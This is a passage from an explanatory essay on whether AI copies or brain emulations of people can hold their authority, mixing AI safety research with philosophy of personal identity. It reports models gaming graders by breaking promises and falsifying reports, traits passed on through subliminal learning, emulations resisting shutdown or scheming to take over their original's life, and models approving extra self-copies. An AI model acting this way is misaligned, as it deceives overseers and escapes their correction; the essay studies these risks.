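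Looking through the training data may not be enough anyway. Also in 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned a second model on the numbers alone. The second model named the owl as its favorite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterward, although the data never mentioned owls. Numbers from a model they had trained to misbehave could pass on misbehavior too.

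The effect generally disappeared when the two models started from different base models, and researchers had again planted the traits. Still, a builder could run into the problem by accident. If the manager left too few emails for fine-tuning, the builder might have a model write a few thousand more in her voice and train a copy of the same model on them. Someone who checked that every email sounded like her could still miss a trait that the emails passed on.

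### Learning to please the grader

In a more recent experiment, researchers looked for a tendency that came from ordinary training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, that the company saved at different points in one run of reinforcement learning. During this training, an automated grader scores the model's work. A model that aims to do what its developers intend and a model that aims to get a high score will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

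To separate the two, the researchers gave the model false beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy of each on documents with the two preferences reversed. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool during a coding task, but could finish the task only by using it.

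| Saved version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted the task done | Broke it when it believed the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The pattern was similar in a second test, which tempted the models to falsify reports. It also appeared in harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. In these choices, the models' tendency to side with the grader over users or developers grew on average during training, though less clearly on some tasks.

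Højmark and colleagues planted the beliefs but not the tendency to act on them. Their evidence is also limited because it comes from a single training run and from research versions without safety training, not the o3 that the public used. Most of the tasks were short programming problems. The fine-tuning could have had unintended effects on the models, and the method needed so much adjustment that failing to find reward-seeking in another model might only mean that the test was badly set up.

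A model with this tendency could do very well in Circle's trial. If it treated the 300 comparisons with Allaire's answers as a grading exercise, it would have a strong reason to match him, but it might lose that reason once nobody compared the answers. Højmark and colleagues note that a model may please its grader as an end in itself or as a means to some other aim, and that their test cannot distinguish between the two.

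Asking the copy directly would not settle whether it has aims of its own. The researchers used invented documents partly because capable models recognize simpler tests. In one example, a prompt openly set a grader's preference against a user's, and GPT-5.5 took the conflict for a test and wrote the code the user would want. Reading a model's reasoning can also miss the problem. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8 in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of attention to grading in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

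### What remains beneath a copy

If a general model has dispositions of this kind, it may or may not keep them when it takes on the role of Allaire. *The persona selection model*, a post by researchers at Anthropic, describes two extreme views of the character that a chatbot normally presents. On the first, the character is a mask worn by an agent that plays the part for its own ends. On the second, the model is like an operating system running a simulation, and the character is like a person inside it, with no agent behind the character. Anthropic is unsure how fully the character explains a model's behavior.

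If the model is like an operating system, a good prompt replaces the usual character with Allaire and leaves no aims but Allaire's. If the character is a mask, whatever was behind the usual character is still there behind Allaire. The usual character may also partly persist. Dumas suggests that one of the post's experiments may show Claude's character steering text toward outcomes it prefers, even outside the part of a conversation that it normally writes. That is one reading of one experiment, but if it is right, Claude's character could also steer text that Claude writes as Allaire.

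Few studies have directly tested copies of real people. The studies by Park and Peng showed that prompted copies drift toward the underlying model's answers, and that richer records reduce this drift but don't eliminate it. The drift is not itself an aim, and neither study tested whether the copies had aims.

The closest test of fine-tuning comes from Højmark and colleagues, who checked their method on models they had trained to serve a known party. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to put users' preferences first. It moved in that direction, but in three of four sets of tasks it still sided slightly more with the grader than with users, as the original model had. Earlier versions had often reverted to OpenAI's ranking of whose instructions count most. The researchers think more varied training data might have fixed this. In a separate check, models that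 had learned to cheat on coding tests kept cheating after fine-tuning on about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of unrelated documents. Those documents weren't meant to stop the cheating, but neither would a person's emails be if they were used to train a copy.

Some of the dispositions that persist may be welcome. When Sadki asked the copy of Karen Watkins to write that she had approved a proposal she had not seen, it refused, perhaps more because of the underlying model's training than because of anything in her records. A copy of a dishonest executive might likewise refuse to commit his frauds. That would make it less faithful to him but safer for everyone else, though the people relying on it would be trusting the model's developer more than the executive.

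A builder could avoid inherited dispositions by training a copy from scratch on one person's records, but even a lifetime of emails is far too little text to produce a model as capable as those that copies now use. Copies will probably keep starting from general models. Before Circle gave a copy of Allaire any power over money, it would need evidence about how closely the copy matches him and about the underlying model, and the model's developer holds most of the evidence about the model.

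## Is the copy the same person as the original?

Circle would need much less evidence about the copy if the copy were Allaire himself. The company already lets him approve budgets without first checking how well he matches his own past decisions. According to the identity argument, the copy has the same authority because it and Allaire are the same person.

"Same" can mean qualitatively identical, or exactly alike, or it can mean numerically identical, or one and the same thing. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) illustrates the difference with two children who have the same bicycle and the same mother. They have two bicycles of the same model, but only one woman is their mother. Tests of behavioral fidelity measure how alike the copy and the original are, whereas granting the copy authority on the grounds of identity requires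 them to be one person.

Likeness can still be evidence of identity. If a caller sounds like Allaire and knows what he said last week, a colleague can reasonably conclude that Allaire is on the line. A court may conclude from matching fingerprints that the defendant is the burglar. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* points out that fingerprints don't make someone the same person, since she could lose her fingers and a stranger could have the same prints. A match is good evidence only when few other things could produce it, and builders design AI copies to match the original.

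### From Locke's memories to relation R

In the 17th century, the English philosopher John Locke described a person as a thinking being that can "consider itself as itself" at different times and places. Many philosophers attribute to him the memory criterion, under which you are the same person as the past person whose experiences you can remember. Locke also called "person" a forensic term, one used to assign actions and their merit to someone. If he was right, a theory of personal identity should help settle who is responsible for a decision, and perhaps who may make it.

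The philosopher Thomas Reid made the best-known objection to the memory criterion in the 18th century. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a student pays a fine for overdue library books. As a middle-aged lawyer, she remembers paying it. In old age, she remembers her legal career but nothing of her youth. By the memory criterion, the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, but the old woman is not the student. That is impossible because identity is transitive: if x = y and y = z, then x = z.

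Parfit (1984) repaired the theory in *Reasons and Persons*. In the chapter *What We Believe Ourselves to Be*, he defines psychological connectedness as the existence of direct connections, such as a memory of an experience, an act that carries out an earlier intention, or a lasting belief or desire. Connectedness over a day is strong if there are at least half as many direct connections as there are over a day in nearly every actual life. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. The old woman has few direct connections to the student, but she is strongly connected to the woman she was yesterday, who was strongly connected to the woman she was the day before, and so on back to the student in the library. The old woman and the student are therefore psychologically continuous.

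Parfit uses "relation R" to mean psychological connectedness and/or continuity with the right kind of cause. Whether an AI copy could have this relation to its original depends largely on which causes count as the right kind.

### What emails can pass on

Parfit distinguishes three readings of "the right kind of cause":

- On the narrow reading, it must be the normal cause, which for memory includes the continued existence of the person's brain.
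- On the wide reading, it can be any reliable cause.
- On the widest reading, it can be any cause at all.

The readings give different answers about Parfit's Teletransporter. This machine scans a traveler on Earth, destroys his body and sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica out of new matter. On the narrow reading, the replica is someone else, because the traveler's brain no longer exists. On the two looser readings, the replica is the traveler, because the process, though unusual, carries over everything in his mind. The same answers would apply to an accurate brain emulation, if it had a mind.

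A model trained on a woman's emails fails the narrow reading, since none of her brain continues in it. Parfit explains the requirement with a climber whose companion shouts something just before the climber falls and loses consciousness. The companion later tells him what the shout was, and years afterward the climber seems to remember hearing it. But people never remember the last moments before a blow like that, so his impression must come from what his companion told him. A copy that "remembers" a dinner because its original described it in an email is in the same position.

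The wide reading looks more favorable because an email is often a fairly reliable guide to its author's thoughts, but even a reliable report of a mental state is different from the state itself. Parfit imagines that Jane, who has never been to Italy, receives copies of some of Paul's memory traces, the changes in his brain that store his memories. She then seems to remember being in Venice and seeing a flash of lightning strike both a bell tower and a tugboat's funnel, and Paul confirms that he saw it. Philosophers call this a quasi-memory, which is like a memory except that the experience may have been someone else's.

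Suppose Paul had instead sent Jane a postcard about the lightning. She would have learned, perhaps very reliably, that he saw it, but she would not have received his memory of it. With the memory traces, she might recall details he had never told anyone. Emails are like the postcard. A person writes them because of her memories, beliefs and intentions, but a model trained on them inherits traces of what she wrote, not those mental states.

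Parfit supports the looser readings with an analogy to artificial eyes. Suppose a device turned light into the signals that natural eyes send to the brain. People might argue about whether its blind user could really see, but what she had would be just as good as seeing. A copy built from emails is more like a blind woman whose friend describes the view to her, because it gets the person's thoughts and memories only as they were described in writing.

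The widest reading does not require a reliable cause, but it still requires enough psychological connections. A person may have several thousand connections to herself yesterday, many of them involving things nobody writes down, such as where she left her keys or why she distrusts a colleague. Annoni and colleagues note that training data contain no record of thoughts, emotions and intentions, which are central to how people decide. The general model fills these gaps with what it learned from other people's writing, so if any causal link were enough, the copy would also be linked to many strangers.

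A copy's correct guess about a person does not count as a connection to that person on any reading. Annoni and colleagues give the example of a copy of Parfit himself, who loved photography. The copy might predict this hobby only because many people of his background share it, while Parfit might have come to love photography on his trips to Venice. The copy would be right, but Parfit's love of photography would not have caused its answer.

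### Rebuilding a person from records

In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) discusses a far more ambitious way of copying someone from records, which he calls reconstructive uploading. The records might include brain scans, medical data, genetic material, recordings, the person's writings and other people's testimony about her. He thinks a superintelligent AI could reconstruct much of the person even from limited records, because its knowledge of the structure of human minds would help it work out the rest.

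A reconstruction would aim for something close to a functional isomorph, a system in which each relevant part of the brain has a counterpart that responds to inputs as that part would. This requires much more than matching a person's answers. Today's copies have no parts that correspond to the original's neurons, so they are not reconstructions in this sense.

Suppose an AI rebuilt Einstein this way. An optimist would say Einstein had in effect woken from a long coma, and a pessimist would say the AI had merely copied him. Chalmers thinks the answer probably depends on one's view of ordinary uploading from a brain scan. He leans toward thinking a person would survive a scan that destroyed her brain, but he would hesitate to have one himself. He is more confident that she would survive if a machine replaced her neurons one at a time while she stayed conscious.

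A copy can share a person's exact organization without being that person. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and so has the same organization. If someone killed the twin, Chalmers would still be alive, so sharing an organization does not make them one person. A copy that shares only a person's behavior has less in common with them, so that does not make it the same person either.

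Philosophers are divided on such cases. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which 38% accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives teletransportation and 31% toward the view that she dies. A bank or a company board would have to decide whose orders to follow without waiting for philosophers to agree.

### When the original is still there

Most current copies have a living original. In the second half of Parfit's story, a new scanner leaves the traveler alive on Earth but damages his heart, so he will die within days. His replica wakes on Mars, and the two talk by video. If the man on Earth pinches himself, the man on Mars feels nothing, so they seem to be two people. In a similar case, Chalmers calls the living man BioDave and his upload DigiDave. He finds it natural to think that BioDave is Dave, and that BioDave, not DigiDave, therefore keeps Dave's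 possessions and friends.

If copies A and B are both the same person as the original, then they are the same person as each other. But if A approves a budget while B refuses it, they are not the same person, so they cannot both be the original. This can happen often with software. Two employees at Circle could ask Allaire's copy about the same project at the same moment, in conversations that share no memory, and get different answers.

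In the 1950s, the philosopher Bernard Williams used the possibility of duplicates to argue against psychological theories of personal identity. He imagined a man named Charles who wakes up with what seem to be the memories of Guy Fawkes, who tried to blow up Parliament in 1605. If that could happen to Charles, it could also happen to his brother Robert, and they could not both be Fawkes. Williams concluded that memory and character are not enough, and that being the same person requires having the same body.

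Parfit avoids the contradiction by adding that psychological continuity makes a later person you only if it has not branched, so when two people are continuous with you, neither is you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a strange consequence of this rule: if copying your brain state into another brain counts as continuity, then making such a copy would end your existence even if it did your body no harm. Under this rule, a good enough copy of Allaire would not gain his authority, and Allaire himself would lose it once the copy existed.

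The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that you are whichever later candidate continues you most closely, as long as it is close enough. If two candidates tie, neither is you. On this view, the living Allaire keeps his job because he continues himself more closely than any software does. But as Chalmers notes, the view makes a person's survival depend on who else exists. A supplier who received an order from the copy would need to know whether Allaire was still alive to tell whether the order came from him.

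On the third view, nobody has to choose between the claimants. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, holds that if a person divides, two people existed all along and shared every stage of their lives until the division. Gilmore, in *Homunculi are people too!*, compares them to two roads that share a stretch and then fork. If a copy of Allaire counted as such a branch, Circle would have had two chief executives from the start.

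Lewis applies the idea to an insurance plan from a science fiction novel. A company records your mind from time to time, and if you die in an accident, it plays the latest recording into a blank brain in a new body. On his account, two people shared your life up to the recording, and one dies while the other goes on. Lewis thinks this would satisfy the desire that at least one of them survive, though not the desire that both do. A finance department would need something more specific than "at least one of us may decide," because it has to know whose decision to follow.

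The three views give these verdicts on a woman whose scan leads to one or two accurate emulations, assuming that emulation is an acceptable cause of continuity:

| | The scan leaves her alive and one emulation runs | The scan destroys her and one emulation runs | The scan destroys her and two emulations run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's non-branching clause | Neither is her | The emulation is her | Neither is her |
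| Nozick's closest continuer | The living woman is her | The emulation is her, if it is close enough | Neither is her |
| Lewis's overlapping persons | Two people shared her life until the scan | There was one person throughout | Two people shared her life until the scan |

In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater argues that uploading could preserve a person only if a mind is an abstract object, like a novel, which can exist in any number of copies. Two conversations with Allaire's copy might then both be Allaire, as two printed copies of *Middlemarch* are both *Middlemarch*. But he would have approved and refused the same budget at the same moment, and the finance department still wouldn't know which decision to follow.

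### Could authority follow what matters in survival?

Parfit thought that whether a later person is you matters much less than people suppose. In his example, surgeons transplant each half of your brain into a different body. If they had saved only one half, you would have survived as the person who received it. When they save both, your relation to each recipient contains everything it would have contained if the other did not exist. Parfit concluded that neither of them is you, but that dividing is about as good for you as ordinary survival.

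His view of identity fits in a short formula:

PI = R + U

For Parfit, what fundamentally matters is relation R, which is psychological connectedness and continuity, whatever its cause. Personal identity also requires uniqueness, meaning that relation R holds between you and only one future person. Parfit thinks uniqueness can add only a little value, because the existence of a second such person does not change your relation to the first.

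Someone might therefore argue that authority should follow relation R instead of identity. If everything the woman had reason to care about in her own survival continues in an emulation, perhaps it should have her powers too. But authority often requires uniqueness, even though uniqueness adds little to the value of survival. Two people who both have what matters in survival still cannot both spend the same $200,000. Parfit lists a similar conflict among the drawbacks of dividing, since both people would want to write the same book and it would be pointless for both to do so.

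Connectedness also weakens over time, while ownership usually does not. A woman of 80 may have few direct connections to the woman who bought her house at 30, but the house is still entirely hers. With advanced dementia she might have even fewer connections, which is why people dispute how far earlier medical instructions should bind a patient. Continuity does not weaken this way, but it can still branch.

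Parfit's argument is about what a person has reason to care about in her own future. The people who must act on her decisions have reasons of their own, such as needing to know who has the final say. *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* raises a related problem for people who hope to be uploaded. It argues that an upload can be you only if identity is a matter of patterns, but that on this view, as Parfit argued, your own survival no longer matters in the way people assume.

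### Bodies, animals and life stories

Other philosophers reject psychological theories. Eric Olson defends animalism, the view that each of us is a human organism. On the usual version, you continue to exist as long as that organism does, whatever happens to your memories. If that is right, neither software that imitates a person nor an emulation could be that person, however accurate it is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument for this view. A human animal is sitting in your chair, and it has your brain, so it apparently thinks your thoughts. If you are something else, which could leave that animal behind, there are two thinkers in the chair, and it is hard to see how you could know which one you are. Defenders of psychological theories usually reply that the animal does not think, but then they have to explain why something with a healthy human brain cannot think.

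Animalism also faces an objection. If a surgeon moved your brain into another head, the person who woke up would remember your life and believe she was you. Animalism implies that you would stay behind, without a brain. Its defenders generally admit that this is hard to accept, but they point out that the view fits every real case so far, because whenever we take someone to have survived or died, a human animal has survived or died.

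Narrative views give a copy a stronger case for being the original, because a copy can tell a life story. In *Personal identity*, Schechtman (2011) describes these views as holding that the unity of a person's life is the unity of a narrative. In Schechtman's own version, people become persons by coming to understand their lives as unfolding stories, and those stories must broadly fit the facts. A copy could tell Allaire's story in the first person, perhaps more fluently than he does. But the copy's claim "I built this company" would be true only if the copy already were Allaire, so telling the story cannot make it him.

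Schechtman's theory mainly concerns which actions and traits belong to someone and make her who she is, rather than what keeps her in existence. A good copy may tell people a lot about who Allaire is in that sense, but so may a good biography, and that doesn't give either one the authority to approve a budget.

### Could a copy become part of the person?

Software might also share a person's identity without being a second version of her. Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, argues that an AI system can become part of the mind of someone who uses it, much as some philosophers think a notebook can become part of the memory of someone who relies on it. Zhao sets three conditions:

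- The system and the person must adapt to each other over a sustained period, for which Zhao proposes at least six months.
- The system must perform the mental function about as well as the person does, including on new cases, and its internal structure must correspond to hers.
- Changes in the system must cause changes in what this particular person goes on to think or do.

A fixed persona made from old records fails these conditions and remains a tool. Zhao measures how much of a person's thinking a system has taken on with a ratio:

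E(t) = Σ wᵢ φ(cᵢ, Aₜ) / Σ wᵢ φ(cᵢ, H₀)

Here φ is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the AI system at time t (Aₜ), or the person at the start (H₀), performs a mental function cᵢ. The weight wᵢ is the importance of that function in the person's daily life. Suppose that planning, writing and judging people have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that the person scores 1 on each. A system that scores 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1 has a ratio of 0.69. That is within the range Zhao assigns to the two deepest levels of integration, although the system can hardly judge people.

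A critic might object that a model of a person's thinking isn't part of that thinking, just as a weather model isn't part of the weather. Zhao replies that the AI system and the person keep changing each other, whereas a weather model is separate from the atmosphere. Anyone who still sees a difference must say what the system lacks. Zhao assumes that mental functions a system can learn from behavior need no component that doesn't show in behavior.

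Kanai and Ma (2026) argue in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* that two systems can respond identically to every possible series of inputs and still work differently inside, and that consciousness may depend on the difference. But Zhao claims only that mental functions can move into software, not that consciousness can, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to.

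Annoni and colleagues object even to calling a copy a "twin". They consider three things the word might require: that people who know the original can't tell the copy's outputs from hers, that the copy is a single coherent agent with access to what she knows and remembers, or that it has conscious experiences like hers. They argue that current systems meet none of these standards. Their evidence on the first is the experiment in which experts tried to pick out Daniel Dennett's answers, but the experts were wrong almost half the time, so it supports them less than they suggest. Their stronger point is that twins are two people, so even a perfect digital twin would not be the original.

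Zhao's theory offers little help to someone who wants a copy to act in Allaire's absence. While the system is part of his thinking, he is taking part in the decision, and the authority is his as usual. If someone disconnects the system and lets it run alone, it becomes what Zhao calls an "autonomous replica", and whether it preserves his identity depends on E(t) at the moment of disconnection. Two replicas started from the same system at that moment would have the same E(t), so we could not use that ratio to tell which of them, if either, was Allaire.

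### One bank account and two equally good copies

Suppose a woman has $60,000 in a bank account when a scan destroys her brain, and technicians start two emulations from the scan an hour later. Both remember opening the account, know the password, and behave as much like her as she did from one day to the next. Their experiences soon differ. By noon, one has asked the bank to send all the money to the woman's daughter, and the other has asked it to leave the money invested.

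If two equally faithful emulations of a customer both claim her account, more tests of fidelity cannot help the bank choose between them. Under Parfit's non-branching clause or Nozick's theory, neither is the customer, so the money would presumably go to her heirs. But either one would have been the customer if the technicians had not started the other. Anyone with the scan could therefore take the account away from a single emulation by starting a second. On Lewis's view, two people were already present when the account was opened, and each emulation continues one of them, but neither ever agreed to share the account.

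The bank could obey whichever emulation wrote first, give each of them half, or require both signatures. Any of these rules might be sensible, but the bank or a court would have to add one, because the emulations' likeness to the customer doesn't provide it. Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)*, treat identity as partly a social construction. If that is right, recognition by the bank and the courts would help determine which emulation was the customer.

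Even when there is only one claimant, being the right person is not enough for authority. A chief executive who resigns on Friday is the same person on Monday, with the same judgment, but she can no longer approve a budget. It is also not always necessary to be the right person. Her successor can approve budgets without being or resembling her, and an executor can spend a dead man's money without being him.

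According to Gurba's *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?* (2023), Olson and the philosopher David Shoemaker go further and hold that numerical identity is irrelevant to practical issues such as moral responsibility. Gurba disagrees, and "irrelevant" seems too strong for authority as well. If a bank has promised to follow a woman's instructions, it needs to know which person she is. But her right to give those instructions comes from her agreement with the bank, and her identity only shows that she is the one who made it.

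The woman could have prevented the dispute by telling the bank, before the scan, that the first emulation to start should control the account. If the law allowed the bank to follow that instruction, the bank would know which emulation to obey, even if the first was the less faithful of the two.

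## Would a perfect copy still act for the original?

For Circle to trust a copy of Allaire, the copy only has to be as trustworthy as he is, not the same person. To test this in the most favorable case, suppose that engineers scan a woman named Nora without harming her and start a brain emulation that matches her exactly at that moment, with no hidden objective that she lacks. Nobody is close to building one. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and the experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gave several reasons not to expect it soon. Still, no copy could be more like Nora, so if likeness is enough for trust, she should be able to trust this one.

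### Dividing $100 with an exact duplicate

Suppose Nora is selfish, and someone offers her and the emulation $100 to divide between them. Nora wants all the money for herself, and the emulation, being just as selfish, wants it all for itself, perhaps to spend on computing time. A less faithful copy that cared only about Nora would have let her have it.

Indexical values are values that refer to their holder, such as wanting oneself and not a duplicate to be rich. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, compares two nationalists who live in different countries and both believe in "my country right or wrong". This shared belief could lead them to fight each other. A commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?*, a post by the AI safety writer Wei Dai, compares a person's idea of herself to a number that tells a computer where on its disk to find data.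 On a computer with different files, the same number leads to different data.

If Nora were an impartial altruist, who gives everyone's well-being equal weight, she and the emulation would agree. This table shows how much each of them values three ways of using the money, if a neighbor would benefit from it three times as much as either of them:

| Who gets the $100 | Selfish Nora | Her emulation | Altruistic Nora | Her emulation |
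|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| The emulation | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The neighbor | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 |

The altruist and the copy both want to give the money to the neighbor, so either could decide for both. Most people are somewhere between selfish and altruistic. If Nora loves her daughter, her emulation does too, and it might look after the daughter's college fund as carefully as Nora would. Trusting it with Nora's own savings would be riskier.

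A test of behavioral fidelity would not reveal this conflict. If a tester asks Nora and the emulation separately who should get the $100, both answer "me", and the tester records a match. *How to Count AIs* (2026) similarly warns that two instances of one AI agent may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

Nora can't prevent the conflict just by deciding beforehand. Another comment on Dai's post describes an egoist who is about to be copied. One of the two resulting people will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other. If the egoist thinks she is equally likely to end up as either, the first option is worth 0.5 to her on average and the second is worth 1, so she wants the chooser to pick the second. After the copying, a selfish chooser picks the first, because it gets 1 from that option and nothing from the second. It does so even though its character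 hasn't changed and it remembers wanting the opposite.

Exact likeness can also help selfish people cooperate. Suppose Nora and the emulation are in identical rooms, and each writes down how much of $100 it wants. If the amounts add up to more than $100, neither gets anything. Because they think alike, they will write the same number, so each does best by writing $50. Armstrong finds strong arguments for this kind of reasoning, though some theories of rational choice reject it because neither choice causes the other. The reasoning also fails if the two are not identical or do not know that they are. It doesn't apply if Nora puts the emulation in charge of her savings, because then only the emulation is deciding. Even where it does apply, it gets Nora only half the money, whereas she would want an emulation sent to collect $100 for her to bring back all of it.

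### Changing what "me" refers to

An engineer might try to solve the problem by editing the emulation so that it wants for Nora whatever she wants for herself. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) describes a related solution for a computer agent that someone has accidentally duplicated. The two agents can stay aligned, meaning they pursue compatible aims, if their sense of self can expand to include new copies.

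Nobody can test this on an emulation, but Hao and Ho (2026) found in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* that training can change what "I" refers to for a language model. They fine-tuned five open models on short statements that identified the model with, for example, its preferences or the process currently running. They then asked each model whether a second, identical installation was the model itself. Before training, the models answered yes less than 1% of the time. Models trained to identify with their preferences answered yes 83% of the time, and those trained to identify with the running process never did. When a maintainer proposed shutting the model down and letting an identical installation take over, the models that identified with their preferences agreed 84% of the time, compared with 11% for those that identified with the running process.

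The training statements contained no wishes or value judgments, but they changed what the models chose. Models that identified with their preferences also approved making an extra copy of themselves 45% of the time, up from 15% before training, although the copy would bring no practical benefit. Hao and Ho studied hypothetical choices by AI models, not copies of people, so the result shows only that such an edit may be possible and may have side effects.

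Even if the edit works perfectly, the engineer can only make the emulation act for Nora by making it less like her. The edited emulation would work all day for someone else's benefit and hand over everything it earned, which the selfish Nora would never do.

### Would an emulation care about its original?

Cole Wyeth, who proposes emulation as a way to build safe AI in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, is more optimistic about unedited emulations. Wyeth defines two claims:

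- *Weak upload sufficiency* holds that a typical emulation cares "at least a little bit" about its original.
- *Strong upload sufficiency* holds that it is possible to get near-perfect alignment between an emulation and its original. The emulation could even act as an agent of the desires she had before the upload, without giving its own well-being special weight.

Wyeth is confident of the weak claim and supports it mostly by predicting how Wyeth would feel as the original and as the emulation. Wyeth would not exploit an emulation for labor, and as an emulation would expect to feel strongly attached to the original. Both would want to protect the same family and friends and to learn the answers to the same mathematical questions. Wyeth also says that no one has offered a solid argument against the weak claim.

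One person's prediction about an experience nobody has had is weak evidence. The claim is still modest enough to be plausible, but it does little to support giving an emulation authority. Most people care at least a little about their brothers and sisters, and some still fight them in court over an inheritance. An emulation could want Nora to live a long and comfortable life and still move half her savings into its own account.

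The strong claim would support much more, but Wyeth thinks it holds approximately for some people and not for others. Some people's copies would be sentimental enough about their originals to serve them almost as slaves in nearly all circumstances. Other people care too much about who gets what they want. Wyeth, for example, wants to spend the next ten thousand years solving math problems, not just to have them solved. Wyeth thinks that an emulation's personal involvement would satisfy such a wish "to a substantial degree". A commenter on the essay asked about people who want power themselves and would not be satisfied if a copy had it. The essay accepts that the transfer can fail for highly indexical values.

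Whether an emulation acts for its original also depends on how people treat it. Wyeth grants that an emulation forced to work constantly for no reward might scheme to take over the original's life, which it remembers as its own. Torture could probably turn almost any emulation against its original. Wyeth considers these cases avoidable, but the first is uncomfortably close to the job many people would want a copy to do. If Nora has her emulation answer her email all night while she sleeps, it may come to resent her for the same reasons she would resent an employer who treated her that way.

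### What changes after the scan

Even if an emulation starts out devoted to Nora, it matches her exactly only at the moment of the scan. She then goes home to her family, while it wakes up on a server and learns that it is the copy. If it runs 100 times faster than she does, it will live through more than eight years while she takes a 30-day vacation. By the time she returns, it may have changed its mind about her investments, her friends or what it owes her.

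Wyeth expects this drift. Without countermeasures, an emulation made from a single scan would have to keep studying its original to know what she currently wants, and knowing this would not make it want the same things. Wyeth suspects that strong alignment would usually decay over time into weak alignment or something worse.

A commenter argued that people's values change even at normal speed, and that a much faster copy would soon diverge from the original. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse the ways their values have changed. The commenter thought this was mostly because people judge the changes by their current values. But for authority, Nora's endorsement of the emulation's new values matters more than its own. If it has come to think over eight years that she should sell her house, she may reasonably object if it sells the house while she's away.

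The emulation escapes many of the penalties that help keep Nora honest, and it has new interests, such as staying switched on and getting enough computing power. If a company runs 50 emulations of her, a weakness that would have led to one bad decision may lead to 50 at once, and each emulation may want to be the one in charge.

The conflict could be sharpest when Nora wants to take her authority back. Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that people generally resist being shut down, which for them means death, and resist having others change their values. A faithful emulation of someone who fears death would presumably fear a shutdown. If Nora decided to switch it off, she would be opposing an emulation that was as determined to live as she is and still controlled her bank account. She could make an agreement about shutdown before the scan, but *Uploading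 Brain into Computer* (2018) asks whether an emulation would be legally responsible for a contract it had no part in signing.

### Did the original deserve the trust?

Even if an emulation always did exactly what its original would do in its place, that would not show that anyone should trust it with more power than the original has had. Imagine a bookkeeper who has handled a company's petty cash honestly for 20 years while an auditor checked every receipt. The company now gives her emulation control of $50 million and dismisses the auditor. If she would steal the money under those conditions, a perfectly faithful emulation will steal it too. Her record doesn't show whether she would, and she may not know either.

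An emulation with human values would not necessarily be safe, because having human desires is very different from wanting what is good for other people. Most people care somewhat about others but usually care more about themselves and their families, which is one reason we have locks, audits and police. Those safeguards work tolerably well on people with ordinary abilities. But an emulation might think much faster than any auditor, copy itself and coordinate with its copies, so a degree of selfishness that is harmless in a bookkeeper could be dangerous in her emulation.

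A commenter on Wyeth's essay described meeting a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people. A perfect emulation of this man would be perfectly aligned with him, so it would share his disregard for others. Wyeth answered that the plan is to emulate many people, so that the others could band together and enforce norms, as people do now. That might work, but the protection would come from the others' power to restrain his emulation, not from its fidelity to him.

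Dai's worry also covers people with good intentions. AI systems often fail under distribution shift, and Dai thinks human judgment may too. *Human safety problem*, a wiki page, quotes a comparison of a human to "a really badly designed AI" that has passed safety tests on only a very narrow range of inputs. An emulation would soon face situations outside that range. For example, it might start a second copy of itself to finish a report, then have to decide an hour later whether it may delete that copy. No one's upbringing prepares them for this question, and an emulation that answers it exactly as Nora would could still answer it badly. In *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, Dai lists power as a particular danger because it may corrupt people's values or reveal what those values were all along.

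This is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't prove that people become dangerous whenever conditions change. People have coped with many conditions that their ancestors never met, and they often notice when a problem is beyond them and ask for help. A careful builder could also keep an emulation in familiar surroundings, with company and time to think, and let it handle only the kinds of decisions that Nora already makes well. Those limits would then be part of the reason to trust it, just as the auditor was part of the company's reason to trust the bookkeeper.

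Likeness to a person may not be the best goal. Carlsmith distinguishes an AI system that safely follows instructions from one whose values are so good that people could let it run the world without correction. The first kind needs to pass up chances to seize power or resist shutdown, and Carlsmith thinks it could do so with motives that are not especially human. Carlsmith also thinks relying on strange motives in systems smarter than people would be extremely dangerous. But for paying routine invoices, the bookkeeper's company might do better with a simple program that stops when told to than with a perfect emulation of her that would rather keep running.

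## Where does legal authority to act for someone come from?

Even if Nora's emulation deserved her complete trust, it could not sell her house, because its good character would not assure a buyer that its signature counted as hers. When one person's signature counts as another's, it is usually because of the law of agency, which covers employees, brokers, lawyers and anyone else who deals with outsiders on someone's behalf.

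### What makes someone an agent

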